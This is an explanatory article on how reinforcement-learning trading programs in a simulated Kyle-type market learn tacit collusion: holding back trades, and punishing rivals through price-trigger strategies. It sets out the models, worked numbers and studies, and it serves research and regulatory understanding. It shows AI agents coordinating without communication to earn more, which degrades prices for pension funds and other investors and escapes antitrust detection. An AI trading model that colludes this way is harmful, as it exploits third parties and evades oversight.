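# Tacit coordination among AI informed traders and the loss of information from prices

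## Why informed traders gain by holding back

In tacit coordination, traders who know something about an asset's value each trade on that knowledge less heavily than they would if they were competing, without any agreement to do so. They earn more as a group as a result. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that trading programs that learn by trial and error come to hold back in this way on their own in simulated markets. Prices in those markets then reflect less of what the traders know.

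Informed traders can gain by holding back because large buy orders push the price up. A trader who learns that a contract will pay more than its current price wants to buy, but each purchase narrows the gap between price and value that the trader profits from. If only one trader knows the value, it can stop buying when one more unit would cost more than it brings in. When several traders know the value, each one's orders reduce the profits of all, but it bears only part of that loss. Together they therefore buy more than would maximize their combined profit.

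### How private information reaches a price

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) gives the standard account of this process, and Dou and colleagues built their simulated market on it. Kyle's market has three kinds of participants. An informed speculator privately learns the asset's value before trading. Noise traders place orders unrelated to that value, perhaps because they need cash or have heard a rumour. A market maker sets the price and takes the other side of the remaining orders.

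The informed speculator places an order without knowing what the noise traders, who order at the same time, will do. The market maker then sees the order flow, which is the sum of all buy and sell orders, but not who placed them. It sets the price equal to the value it expects the asset to have given that sum. Friedrich and Teichmann (2020), in *Deep Investing in Kyle's Single Period Model*, explain that a larger sum makes it more likely that the informed order is large too, which would mean that the asset is worth more than average. So the market maker raises the price when the sum is high and lowers it when the sum is low. The noise traders' orders camouflage the speculator's. On average, the speculator profits from the noise traders' losses and the market maker breaks even.

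The algebra is short. Let the value v follow a normal distribution with average v̄ and standard deviation σv, and let the noise traders' combined order follow a normal distribution with average zero and standard deviation σu, the noise trading risk. Kyle proved that there is exactly one equilibrium in which both sides follow linear rules. The price is

p = v̄ + λy,

where y is the order flow and λ is the price impact, or how far the price moves per unit of order flow. A speculator who orders x units expects to earn (v − v̄ − λx)x. The bracket is the profit on each unit, and it shrinks as the order grows; the product is largest at x = (v − v̄)/(2λ). The market maker, for its part, needs a λ that makes the price the best available estimate of the value when the speculator trades in this way. Only λ = σv/(2σu) meets both conditions.

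Take σv = 1 and σu = 250, which give a price impact of 1/500. If the asset is worth one unit more than average, the speculator buys 250, which raises the price by half a unit on average and gives an expected profit of 125. The speculator stops there, although the price is still on average half a unit below the asset's value. Kyle measures how informative the price is by how much uncertainty about the value remains once the price is known. By this measure, half of the private information has reached the price. If σu doubles, the extra noise trading hides a larger order, so the speculator buys twice as much and expects twice the profit, but the price is as informative as before.

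Anyone who trades large amounts on private information holds back to some degree. In this model, even a lone speculator, who has nobody to coordinate with, does this, so only restraint beyond that point needs explaining.

Other people rely on the resulting price. An investor with no special knowledge of a company pays roughly what its shares are worth only if better-informed traders have already moved the price there. A company that sells new shares too cheaply gives up too much ownership for the money, and one with overpriced shares can finance projects that are not worth funding. Dou and colleagues have in mind options and futures that are about to expire, which pension funds and insurers buy as protection against short-term risks. These buyers overpay when informed speculators know that a contract will pay little but sell too few contracts to bring its price down. Dou told Fortune (2025)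 that financial regulators want markets to be competitive and efficient as well as stable.

The value of better prices is harder to determine. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, reports on the Taiwan stock exchange's 2020 switch from frequent batch auctions, which collect orders and clear them at intervals, to continuous trading. Prices of small and medium-sized companies' shares became more efficient, and the shares became easier to trade and earned unusually high returns. But faster traders took more of the gains and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more, so better prices may not fully explain the high returns.

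Informed traders do need some profit, since nobody would pay for research if prices already reflected everything it could turn up. Dou and colleagues leave this out. Their speculators simply receive the information each period and choose only how heavily to trade on it.

### Two traders who know the same thing

Now suppose two informed speculators learn the asset's value, which is again a dollar above average. The price impact is 1/500, so 500 units of net buying raise the price by a dollar. The figures that follow are averages over the noise orders, which average zero.

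The price impact in the main simulations of Dou and colleagues is almost the same, but for a reason absent from Kyle's model. Their market also contains information-insensitive investors, who buy when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and sell when it is above, without inferring news from the price. These investors sell 500 units for every dollar the price is above that average. A net purchase of 500 units therefore raises the price by about a dollar, regardless of what the purchase may reveal about the asset's value.

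Suppose each speculator buys 125 units. Their total of 250 raises the price by 50 cents, so each unit costs 50 cents less than it is worth and each speculator earns 62.5. Their joint profit cannot be higher, because 250 is what a lone speculator would buy. The orders that maximise the informed speculators' joint profit are called the cartel benchmark.

However, either trader can earn more by buying more while the other stays at 125. If one buys 187.5, the price rises by 62.5 cents and the margin falls to 37.5 cents. The first trader then earns 70.3 and the second 46.9. The first gains 7.8 and the second loses 15.6, so the first trader benefits even though their combined profit falls. The second trader's best reply to 187.5 is to buy 156. The first trader's best reply to that is 172, the second's is then 164, and the quantities converge to about 167 each.

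When each trader orders 167, neither gains by changing its order alone. This one-period Nash equilibrium is the competitive benchmark. The two orders total 333, the price rises by 67 cents, and each trader earns 55.6. Each trader's cartel profit is 9/8 of that. Even at this competitive benchmark, the price moves only two thirds of the way to the value, and both traders still make money.

The general formulas follow from asking who bears the cost of one more unit. Let I be the number of informed speculators and X their total order, with the value one unit above average. An extra unit brings its buyer a margin of 1 − λX, and it also raises the price of every unit already in the orders by λ. A trader acting alone counts only the higher price of its own units, λx. It keeps buying until 1 − λX = λx, and when all traders do the same, each ends up ordering

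1/((I + 1)λ).

A cartel counts the higher price of everybody's units, λX. It stops at 1 − λX = λX, so the total is 1/(2λ) and each member orders

1/(2Iλ).

For any other value, the traders' orders equal these orders times v − v̄, the difference between the asset's value and its average. A trader's trading intensity is the size of their order per unit of this difference.

With λ = 1/500 and a value one unit above average, the formulas give these figures:

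| Informed speculators | Competitive order, each | Cartel order, each | Competitive profit, each | Cartel profit, each | Price rise under competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 250 | 125 | 125 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 167 | 125 | 55.6 | 62.5 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 125 | 83 | 31.3 | 41.7 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 83 | 50 | 13.9 | 25.0 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 45 | 25 | 4.1 | 12.5 | 0.91 |

A cartel of any size raises the price by only 0.50, while under competition each additional trader brings the price closer to the value. The reward for restraint therefore grows with the number of traders. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026), which tests for punishment among learning traders in a similar market, gives the same ratios of cartel to competitive profit, 9/8 for two traders and 4/3 for three. With ten traders the ratio is about three. But the gain from defecting also grows. One member of a ten-trader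 cartel could earn 37.8 instead of 12.5 in a period by abandoning it.

These figures hold the price impact fixed. In Kyle's own market, the market maker would adjust it, and restraint would raise profits by less. With σu = 250 as before, the formulas that Tran and Yu derive for such a market maker imply that two competing speculators would face a price impact of about 1/530 rather than 1/500, because each unit of order flow reflects a smaller difference in value when informed trading is heavier. Each speculator would earn 58.9, compared with 62.5 in the cartel. The cartel would therefore raise profits by about 6 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent when the price impact is fixed. Two-thirds of the private information would reach the price under competition and half under the cartel.

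Rivalry has a similar effect when traders can spread their orders over many rounds of trading in one asset. Kyle's lone speculator then trades on his information gradually, because buying early raises the price he pays later. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, modelled several speculators with the same information and found that they reveal most of it very quickly. As the time between rounds shrinks towards zero, they reveal all of it immediately.

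The result depends on the traders having the same information. Vives (2009), in *Price and information dynamics in financial markets*, describes later models in which each trader holds a different piece of information and does better to wait for the others to reveal theirs. In one of them, prices late in trading are more informative with a single informed trader than with several competing ones. This exception does not apply to the market of Dou and colleagues, where every speculator knows the value exactly and each asset lasts only one period.

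### Restraint without an agreement

Two speculators could arrive at 125 each by agreeing on it, but an explicit agreement requires communication, which can leave evidence. Goldstein (2026), who co-wrote the main study, observes that detecting human collusion depends on evidence of explicit communication or shared intent. Dou and colleagues add that American antitrust law covers collusive practices in financial markets, but that enforcers look for the same kind of evidence.

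Economists generally use "tacit collusion" to mean restraint that competitors sustain without an agreement, each holding back because of how it expects the others to respond if it stops. In the two-trader example, a trader who buys 187.5 instead of 125 gains 7.8 at once. If the other trader then abandons restraint too, both return to the competitive orders, and each loses 6.9 per period for as long as this lasts. Ignoring any discount for delay, two such periods cost more than the initial gain, so a trader who foresees them has a reason to stay at 125 even without an agreement.

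Dou and colleagues define a collusive equilibrium more broadly than Tran and Yu do. Traders must jointly earn more than in the competitive benchmark, and each must be able to gain in the short run by departing from its order, at a cost to the others. Orders of 125 satisfy both conditions. Unlike Tran and Yu, Dou and colleagues don't require that anyone punish a departure.

In an example from their paper, each of two speculators wrongly believes that the other trades as if alone and will buy 250. The best reply to 250 is 125, so both buy 125 and earn cartel profits, although neither fears punishment or plans to punish the other. An observer who sees only their profits cannot tell them from two traders who restrain each other through the threat of punishment. In everyday speech, "collusion" has a narrower meaning still. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*,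 takes it to mean a secret agreement and objects to using the word where the study itself reports no such agreement.

Economists have tended to think that people need to talk to keep up this restraint, a view that Dou and colleagues trace to historical cartels and laboratory experiments. But trading programs that adjust their own behaviour may arrive at restraint without talking.

### Programs that learn from their profits

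In reinforcement learning, a program observes its situation, takes an action, receives a numerical reward for the result, and revises its estimate of what that action is worth in that situation. Most of the time it takes the action with the best estimate. Sometimes it explores by picking an action at random, because otherwise it would learn nothing about actions it had never tried. For a trading program, the situation might consist of the asset's value and the last price, the action is the size of the order, and the reward is the profit. The program's designer doesn't have to specify how the market maker sets prices or that the program has rivals. Dou and colleagues use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps the estimates in a table.

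Such programs are already used in finance. Quantitative hedge funds typically have one team that estimates what an asset is worth and another that turns the estimate into orders, and the programs in the study do the second team's job. According to Dou and colleagues, hedge funds often train programs of this type in simulated markets before letting them trade with real money, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning. Data on how these programs affect one another in live markets are scarce, as Goldstein acknowledges, so the evidence on whether they restrain their trading comes from simulation.

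A single program learning to trade on private information can end up trading as Kyle's model predicts. Friedrich and Teichmann trained two neural networks in turn, one as the informed speculator and one as the market maker, each with the objective Kyle gave it. The pair reached Kyle's equilibrium within eight rounds of training, even when the speculator's first orders were pure noise. The networks improved by direct optimisation on simulated trades, which is easier than learning only from one's own profits. Learning is harder still when two or more speculators learn side by side, because the profit each earns from an order depends on what the others have learned so far. No general theorem establishes where learners in a market this complex will end up.

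Research on this question began in product markets. In *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello studied Q-learning programs that set prices for competing firms. They found, as Tran and Yu recount, that the programs learned to punish a rival's price cut. A firm in that game can see its rival's price, but an informed speculator sees only the market price, which reflects the rival's order combined with those of the noise traders.

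## The simulated market and its learning traders

Dou and colleagues tested whether programs can learn restraint when they observe their rivals only through the market price. They repeated Kyle's one-period market indefinitely and replaced its informed speculators with Q-learning programs. They also changed how the price forms, making it less efficient than in Kyle's market. In their theory, traders can police one another through the price only if pricing is somewhat inefficient.

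### A new asset every period

In each period the participants trade a new asset, which expires at the end of the period and pays out its value v. The values are independent draws from a normal distribution whose mean v̄ and standard deviation are both 1. Every informed speculator learns v exactly before trading. As in Kyle's market, none of them sees the noise traders' combined order u, whose standard deviation is σu.

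Because each asset lasts only one period, a speculator can't spread its buying over several rounds, as the lone speculator does in the multi-round version of Kyle's model. No one carries a position into the next period, and no one can run out of money. What the speculators do in one period affects the next only through the information they retain.

The information-insensitive investors follow a fixed rule. Their combined order is

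z = −ξ(p − v̄),

where p is the price and ξ is the number of units they sell for each unit by which the price exceeds the average value. Dou and colleagues take this rule from a model by Kyle and Xiong (2001), in which an investor who chooses a portfolio sensibly, but learns nothing from prices, can end up trading this way. They have two groups in mind. Some retail investors look for patterns in past prices and expect a price that has risen unusually far to fall back. Institutions that buy expiring contracts as protection buy more of them when they are cheap.

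### How the market maker sets the price

The market maker sees the order flow y and knows how the information-insensitive investors will respond to any price. Whatever imbalance remains, y + z, the market maker must take on as inventory. Kyle's market maker doesn't mind holding inventory, but this one does, and chooses the price that minimises the expected value of

(y + z)² + θ(p − v)²,

given y. The first term is the cost of inventory. The second is the pricing error, and θ is the weight the market maker gives it. Dou and colleagues interpret θ as the benefit of accurate prices to the market maker's business, such as attracting more trading. They fix it at 0.1 throughout.

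Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives a weighted average of two prices:

p = [ξ²/(ξ² + θ)] × (v̄ + y/ξ) + [θ/(ξ² + θ)] × E[v | y].

At the price v̄ + y/ξ, the information-insensitive investors take the other side of the whole order flow and the market maker holds nothing. E[v | y] is the value the market maker expects the asset to have given the order flow, which is Kyle's efficient price. If that expectation rises by γ for each unit of order flow, the price impact is

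λ = (ξ + θγ)/(ξ² + θ).

As ξ shrinks towards zero, the investors stop responding to the price. The market maker then can't use the price to reduce its inventory and aims only to price the asset correctly, so λ approaches γ and the price approaches Kyle's. As ξ grows, a small change in price is enough to make the investors absorb a large order, and λ approaches 1/ξ.

In their main simulations, Dou and colleagues set ξ to 500. The θγ term is then negligible and λ is almost exactly 1/500, so the market maker's beliefs about the asset's value have almost no effect on the price. The price still carries information, but only because the speculators' orders push it toward the value.

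For comparison, they ran markets with ξ = 5. They say such a market has so few information-insensitive investors that the market maker concentrates on discovering the asset's value, much as in Kyle's model, but their pricing rule doesn't support this. With ξ = 5 and θ = 0.1, the efficient price has a weight of only 0.4 per cent and λ is still about 1/5. The two weights would be equal at a ξ of about 0.3.

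What does change at ξ = 5 is the scale of trading. The price impact is a hundred times as large, so the speculators' orders are a hundred times smaller, and noise orders of a given size are a hundred times larger by comparison. The pricing rule and the formula for competitive orders give these figures for two speculators and an asset worth one unit more than average:

| ξ | σu | Price impact λ | Competitive order, each | Typical noise order as a share of the two competitive orders | Price change from a typical noise order |
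|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 167 | 0.03% | 0.0002 |
| 500 | 100 | 0.002 | 167 | 30% | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 3% | 0.02 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 3,000% | 20 |

A "typical" noise order here is one standard deviation in size. In the first market, noise is almost absent. In the last, it is far larger than everything else, since the asset's value typically differs from its average by only about 1. The two middle markets also differ, although Dou and colleagues group both with the last as markets where prices carry little information. With ξ = 5 and σu = 0.1, noise orders are small compared with informed orders.

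### The table of estimates

Each program keeps a table of Q-values. An entry Q(s, x) is the program's current estimate of the long-run payoff from placing order x in state s. The state consists of last period's price, last period's value and the current value.

The program needs the last value as well as the last price because the price alone doesn't show how heavily the speculators traded. With two speculators, a price about 0.60 above average could mean that they traded as a cartel and the asset was worth 1.20 more than average, or that they competed and it was worth only 0.90 more. The programs have separate table entries for the two situations, so they can come to trade differently in them without reasoning about the difference.

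To keep the table finite, Dou and colleagues replace the normal distribution of values with ten equally likely values and round the price to one of 31 levels. This makes 31 × 10 × 10 = 3,100 states. In each state the program can choose among 15 orders, so the table has 46,500 entries. The researchers deliberately give the programs a short memory. When the programs were also given past order flow or a longer history of prices and values, they restrained their trading more.

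The program begins with rough estimates and corrects one entry per period, by the rule

new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [π + ρ × max Q(s′, x′)].

Here s is the program's state when it placed order x, and π = (v − p)x is its profit from that order. The next period starts in state s′, and max Q(s′, x′) is the highest estimate among the 15 orders available there. The expression in square brackets is therefore a new estimate of the order's value. It is the profit just earned plus the profit expected from then on if the program places the orders with the highest estimates.

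The discount factor ρ is 0.95, so a profit one period ahead is worth 95 per cent of the same profit now, and a steady profit of 50 per period is worth 1,000 in total. Simpler learning programs, called bandit algorithms, track only the immediate payoff of each action. Dou and colleagues point out that Q-learning also accounts for how an action changes the program's next state. If a large order tends to lead to a state in which everyone earns less, the lower later profits gradually reduce that order's Q-value.

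The forgetting rate α gives the newest experience a weight of 0.01. After 100 more updates, that experience keeps about 37 per cent of its original weight. Each estimate therefore mostly reflects the last few hundred times the program placed a given order in a given state. The estimate would settle on the true average only if α shrank towards zero over time. Dou and colleagues keep α constant, as they say practitioners often do, so runs of good or bad luck can still shift the estimates.

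### Which orders the programs can try

The 15 orders depend on the asset's value. They are evenly spaced and range from below the cartel order to above the competitive one, with a margin at each end equal to a tenth of the gap between the two. For an asset worth one unit more than average in the ξ = 500 market, the smallest order is 121 and the largest 171, compared with 125 in the cartel and 167 under competition. The programs aren't given these benchmarks, but their designers used them to set the menu, so no program can trade far too much or too little.

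The starting estimates don't favour restrained trading. Each estimate begins at the discounted profit its order would earn if the rivals chose from the menu at random and there were no noise. With two speculators, the best reply to such a rival is an order of 177, which is more than the menu allows, so both programs start with their highest estimate on the largest order. Dou and colleagues report that other starting values make little difference.

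The probability ε that a program explores, by choosing one of the 15 orders at random, falls according to

ε = e^(−βn),

where n is how often the current value has come up so far and β is 5×10⁻⁷, or one two-millionth. Each of the ten values comes up about once every ten periods. After 10 million periods a program still chooses at random 61 per cent of the time. The share falls to 8 per cent after 50 million periods and 0.7 per cent after 100 million.

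By the end of this process, each program has tried each of the 15 orders at random about 1.33 million times. These trials are spread over 3,100 states, so each table entry would receive about 430 of them if every state came up equally often. But some combinations of price and value are much rarer than others, and their entries receive fewer.

### One period from start to finish

Take the market with ξ = 500 and σu = 100, and suppose the asset is worth 2, one unit more than average. (The closest value in the simulations is 2.04.)

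1. Each program looks up its state and either explores or chooses the order with its highest estimate. The first buys 128 and the second, which happens to explore, buys 149.

2. The noise traders buy 43, so the order flow is 320. The market maker sees only this total.

3. The market maker sets the price. An order flow of 320 at a price impact of 1/500 raises it by 0.64, to 1.64.

4. The information-insensitive investors see a price 0.64 above average and sell 320 units. The market maker is left with almost no inventory.

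5. The asset pays out 2. Each unit has earned its buyer 0.36, so the first program makes 46 and the second 54.

6. The next period begins with a new asset and a new value. The state now consists of the price of 1.64, rounded to the nearest level, the old value of 2 and the new value. Each program uses this state to correct the entry for the order it has just placed.

If the first program's estimate for its order was 1,080, and its best estimate in the new state is 1,060, the new information is 46 + 0.95 × 1,060 = 1,053. The corrected estimate is 0.99 × 1,080 + 0.01 × 1,053, or about 1,079.7. Without the noise traders' 43 units, the order would have earned 57 instead of 46. The program cannot separate this bad luck from the effect of its own order or its rival's. It also doesn't calculate what the other 14 orders would have earned, so their entries stay the same.

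The market maker also learns from experience. It keeps a record of the last 10,000 periods and fits two straight lines to it. The first estimates ξ by relating the information-insensitive investors' orders to the price, and the second estimates γ by relating the asset's value to the order flow. The market maker then puts both estimates into the formula for λ.

As in Kyle's market, the price impact λ depends in principle on how heavily the speculators trade, and γ would rise if they traded less heavily. But the investors follow their rule without error, so the market maker can infer ξ exactly from the record, and γ has almost no weight. When ξ = 500, λ therefore stays at about 1/500 whatever the programs learn. Dou and colleagues obtained similar results when a Q-learning program set the price instead.

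### How long the programs train

The baseline experiments have two speculators. According to an earlier version of the study, from March 2025, both use the same algorithm with the same settings. In that version, Dou and colleagues say this uniformity helps produce restraint but is not necessary for it. The later version includes tests in which the speculators have different forgetting rates.

Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of ξ and σu. Each session starts from a randomly chosen state and has its own random values and noise orders, so differences between sessions show how much the outcome depends on chance. A session counts as converged once, in every state, each program's highest-estimate order has stayed the same for a million consecutive periods. All 1,000 sessions continue until every one has converged.

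Convergence took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods, depending on the market and the session. On a cluster with 400 processor cores, one experiment could take up to six hours.

Convergence means that the programs have stopped changing their preferred orders, but a program might still do better with a different order. As exploration dies out, a program stops placing orders it rates poorly, so it may never correct an estimate that is too low. To find out what the converged programs have learned, Dou and colleagues disturb the market or force one program to change its order, then watch what the others do.

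Their July 2025 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper is still the current version. Dou's online list of papers, *Research*, also links to a separate appendix with the proofs and many of the robustness tests. The *American Economic Review* has invited Dou and colleagues to revise and resubmit the study.

### Measuring restraint by profit

Dou and colleagues summarise each session by a profit index,

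Δ = (π − πN)/(πM − πN),

where π is the speculators' average profit after convergence, πN their profit in the competitive benchmark and πM their profit in the cartel benchmark. The index is 0 if they earn what competitors would earn and 1 if they earn as much as a cartel.

With two speculators and ξ = 500, the competitive and cartel benchmarks are close together. The ten simulated values vary a little less than the normal distribution they approximate, so average profits per speculator are 48.9 under competition and 55.0 in a cartel. In the low-noise market the index averaged about 0.75, which corresponds to a profit of 53.5, 9 per cent more than under competition.

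An index of 0.75 also suggests more restraint than there is. Go back to an asset worth one unit more than average, and let X be the speculators' total order. Their joint profit is (1 − λX)X, which can be rewritten as

1/(4λ) − λ(X − XM)²,

where XM = 1/(2λ) is the cartel's total order. The first term is the cartel's profit. The second is what the speculators lose by trading more or less than the cartel would, and it grows with the square of the distance. Near the cartel order, a change in trading therefore costs very little, whereas near the competitive order it matters much more.

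Tran and Yu measure restraint by the orders themselves. Their intensity index is 0 when total trading intensity equals that of the competitive benchmark and 1 when it equals that of the cartel. Call it D. At an intensity index of D, the speculators have covered a share D of the distance from the competitive order to the cartel order, so a share 1 − D remains. Since the lost profit depends on the square of what remains,

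Δ = 1 − (1 − D)².

If D is one half, the profit index Δ is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. In the example with two speculators, each then trades 146, halfway between the competitive 167 and the cartel's 125, for a total of 292. The price rises by 58 cents, leaving a margin of 42 cents, and each speculator earns 60.8. That profit is three quarters of the way from the competitive 55.6 to the cartel's 62.5, but the price has moved only halfway from its competitive level of 67 cents above average to the cartel's 50 cents. Even with a quarter of the cartel's restraint (D = 0.25), Δ is 0.44.

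This conversion assumes that λ is fixed and that the speculators trade with the same, constant intensity. If their orders vary around the same average, they earn less, because the profit they give up grows with the square of the distance from the cartel order. This may be why the forward-looking Q-learning traders in Tran and Yu's own market had an intensity index of 0.86 but a profit index of only 0.46. With steady, equal orders, that intensity index would have meant a profit index of 0.98.

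The menu of orders also affects how to read the index, because the middle of the menu lies exactly halfway between the benchmarks. Two programs that always picked from the 15 orders at random would trade, on average, with an intensity index of one half. Their profits would be slightly lower than those of steady traders, and their profit index would be about 0.68. An index near 0.75 is therefore not enough to show that the programs have learned to hold back. Stronger evidence comes from a version of the low-noise market in which the programs couldn't see the last price. The index fell to zero there, although the menu was the same.

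## How traders can detect and punish aggressive trading through the price

In the two-trader example, either speculator can raise its profit from 62.5 to 70.3, at the other's expense, by buying 187.5 units instead of 125. The threat of punishment can keep both at 125 only if they care enough about future profits and each can tell from the price when the other has bought more. The theory of such threats assumes fully rational traders, who know how the market works and can calculate each other's incentives. Learning programs lack this knowledge, but the theory indicates in which markets punishment could sustain their restraint.

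### If traders could see each other's orders

Suppose the traders see each other's orders after every period, and the asset is always worth one unit more than average. Both follow a rule called a grim trigger. Each buys 125 as long as both have always done so, and 167 in every period after either has bought more than 125. The threat is credible because 167 is the competitive order, so neither trader could gain by buying less on its own.

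With a discount factor of ρ, a trader who always buys 125 expects profits worth 62.5/(1 − ρ). A trader who deviates earns 70.3 now and 55.6 in every later period, which is worth 70.3 + 55.6ρ/(1 − ρ). Multiplying both amounts by 1 − ρ shows that restraint pays if

62.5 ≥ 70.3(1 − ρ) + 55.6ρ.

So ρ must be at least

(70.3 − 62.5)/(70.3 − 55.6).

With unrounded profits, this fraction is 9/17, or 0.529. Tran and Yu derive the same threshold, and a threshold of 0.571 for three traders. Their formula gives 0.75 for ten traders. The thresholds don't depend on the price impact because it scales all the profits in the fraction equally.

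Dou and colleagues set ρ at 0.95, far above these thresholds. At that value, losing 6.9 in every future period is equivalent to losing 132 today, about 17 times the 7.8 a trader gains by deviating.

Deterring deviation takes more patience when the asset's value varies. The gain from deviating grows with the square of the distance between the value and its average, whereas the future loss depends only on typical values, so a trader is most tempted when the value is extreme. In the simulations of Dou and colleagues, the most extreme values are 1.64 units from the average. Deviating at those values gains 21 instead of 7.8, and ρ must be at least about 0.78 to deter it. The traders' ρ is 0.95, so they would be patient enough to sustain full restraint if orders were visible.

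### Reading a rival's order from the price

In the actual market the speculators see only the price. Each can still learn something about its rival, because it knows the asset's value, its own order and how far the price moves per unit of order flow.

In the period described earlier, the price revealed an order flow of 320. The first trader can subtract its own order of 128 to find that its rival and the noise traders together bought 192. The noise traders bought 67 if the rival bought 125, or 4.5 if the rival bought 187.5. When the standard deviation of noise orders is 100, neither noise figure is unusual, so the trader can't tell which happened. If the standard deviation were 0.1, the combined figure would be within a few tenths of the rival's order.

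Firms that sell the same product face a similar problem when they can't see each other's output. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed how such firms can still restrain one another. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, explain that the firms hold back output until the price falls below a critical level, and then fight a price war. A low price may mean that a firm has overproduced, or only that demand was weak.

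In equilibrium no firm overproduces, and every firm can work this out. Each price war is therefore the result of bad luck. The firms must fight it anyway, because overproducing would become profitable if they did not punish low prices.

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986) found in *Optimal Cartel Equilibria with Imperfect Monitoring* that the best scheme of this kind in which all firms behave alike needs only two regimes, collusion and a price war. The latest price alone determines whether firms switch between them. During the war, firms produce even more than they would under ordinary competition, because very low prices make a return to collusion more likely.

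### The price-trigger strategy

Dou and colleagues adapt this idea to informed trading. When the asset is worth more than average, the speculators buy, so aggressive trading makes the price too high rather than too low. The speculators trade with restraint until the price passes

(expected price under restraint) + ωλσu.

Here λσu is how far a typical noise order moves the price, and ω is the number of such movements the speculators tolerate. If the asset is worth less than average, the speculators sell, and the threshold is the same distance below the expected price.

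For example, suppose the asset is worth one unit more than average, λ = 1/500 and σu = 100. Cartel orders then raise the price by 0.50 on average, and a typical noise order moves it by 0.20. With ω = 1.5, the threshold is 0.50 + 1.5 × 0.20 = 0.80 above the average value.

After the price passes the threshold, the speculators switch to competitive orders in the next period with probability η. They remain in this punishment regime with the same probability in each later period, for at most T periods. A low η or a small T makes the punishment milder.

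All the speculators know the asset's value and see the price, so they all know when the price has passed the threshold, and no one has to announce the punishment. They can also coordinate the random part of the punishment without talking, because, as Sannikov and Skrzypacz point out, firms can use the price in place of a coin toss.

The punishment falls on everyone, including the traders who held back, because the price depends only on the total order and speculators who coordinate tacitly have no records of one another's trades. Sannikov and Skrzypacz describe how a similar problem hampered a cartel of companies that produced the amino acid lysine. Its members first tried to keep to a target price, but when the price was low they could only blame one another. They then had their trade association collect each company's output figures every month, and agreed that any company that sold too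 much would have to buy from those that had sold too little.

### Why false alarms are unavoidable

The traders cannot avoid needless punishment by setting the threshold so high that noise never reaches it. Each could then buy a little more without risk, and all would do so until their orders brought the price close enough to the threshold for noise to sometimes push it over. Only the risk of punishment stops a trader from adding one more unit, and noise makes that risk present even when everybody keeps to the agreed order.

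Dou and colleagues make the same point with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which limits how often a statistical test can detect a real change for a given rate of false alarms. They rule out very large values of ω because a trigger that almost never gives a false alarm will also miss most small deviations.

When noise is low, false alarms can be very rare. Suppose again that the asset is always worth one unit more than average and that punishment is permanent. With σu = 0.1, a threshold 3.9 standard deviations above the expected price is enough to keep both traders at 125. Noise alone pushes the price past this threshold about once in 22,000 periods, while a trader who bought one extra unit would almost certainly trigger punishment.

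With σu = 100, the same kind of threat fails. The table shows the effect of a trader buying 187.5 instead of 125 when ρ = 0.95. Punishment is again permanent, since a shorter one would deter less.

| Threshold ω | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of punishment after buying 187.5 | Loss if punishment begins | Expected cost of deviating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 55% | 20 | 4.6 |
| 1.0 | 16% | 35% | 35 | 6.4 |
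| 1.5 | 7% | 19% | 61 | 7.2 |
| 2.0 | 2% | 8% | 97 | 5.7 |
| 3.0 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 135 | 1.0 |

The expected cost of deviating is the increase in the chance of punishment multiplied by the loss from punishment, discounted by one period. If the threshold is low, a false alarm would soon end the restraint anyway, so the deviating trader has little to lose. If the threshold is high, the trader has more to lose, but the deviation will probably go unnoticed. At any threshold, the expected cost is at most about 7.2, which is less than the 7.8 the trader gains by deviating.

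Smaller deviations are even harder to deter, because the first few extra units bring the largest gain per unit and barely change the price. For example, a trader who buys 135 instead of 125 gains 2.3, but the expected cost is less than 0.9 at any threshold.

The traders could settle for less restraint, which would leave each of them less tempted to deviate. Under the same assumptions, though, they can sustain full cartel orders only up to a σu of about 32, and they can't sustain any restraint above about 64. Close to either limit, a false alarm would occur every eight periods on average, so the restraint wouldn't last long.

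These limits apply when the punishment is competitive trading, which is the only punishment in Dou and colleagues' scheme. Harsher punishments, like the price wars of Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, could deter aggressive trading more strongly.

### Why less noise doesn't help in Kyle's market

Dou and colleagues prove that a price-trigger equilibrium is possible only if noise trading risk, σu, is small enough and ξ is large enough relative to θ. Here ξ is the strength of the information-insensitive investors' response to the price, and θ is the weight the market maker gives to pricing errors.

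The first case follows from the arithmetic above. In the second, the market becomes Kyle's as ξ approaches zero. Speculators in that market order less when there is less noise to hide their orders, so low noise doesn't make it easy for them to monitor each other.

Tran and Yu prove that in Kyle's market the amount of noise only sets the unit in which everyone measures orders. Multiply σu by any number k. If the speculators also multiply their orders by k, the order flow becomes k times as large, and the market maker divides the price impact by k. The price is then the same as before, since

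(λ/k) × (ky) = λy.

Each unit earns the same profit as before, and every trader's total profit is k times as large. Multiplying all profits by the same number doesn't change which order is best after any history of prices. Every equilibrium, including those that rely on punishment, therefore has a counterpart at every other noise level. If price triggers fail at one noise level in Kyle's market, they fail at all of them.

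With σu = 250, a market maker who expects cartel orders sets the price impact at 1/500. The cartel order is 125 units and the deviating order is 187.5, a difference of 62.5 units, or a quarter of the standard deviation of noise trading. With σu = 25, the price impact is 1/50 and the orders are 12.5 and 18.75. The difference is 6.25 units, again a quarter of the standard deviation.

For I traders, Tran and Yu give the size of the deviation as

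(I − 1)/(2I)

standard deviations of noise for each unit by which the asset's value differs from its average, where values have a standard deviation of 1. This is a third for three traders and stays below a half however many there are.

In the two-trader example, a trigger that raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time would catch only about 8 per cent of deviations. Tran and Yu saw such false alarms when they instructed a language model to punish based on order flow alone.

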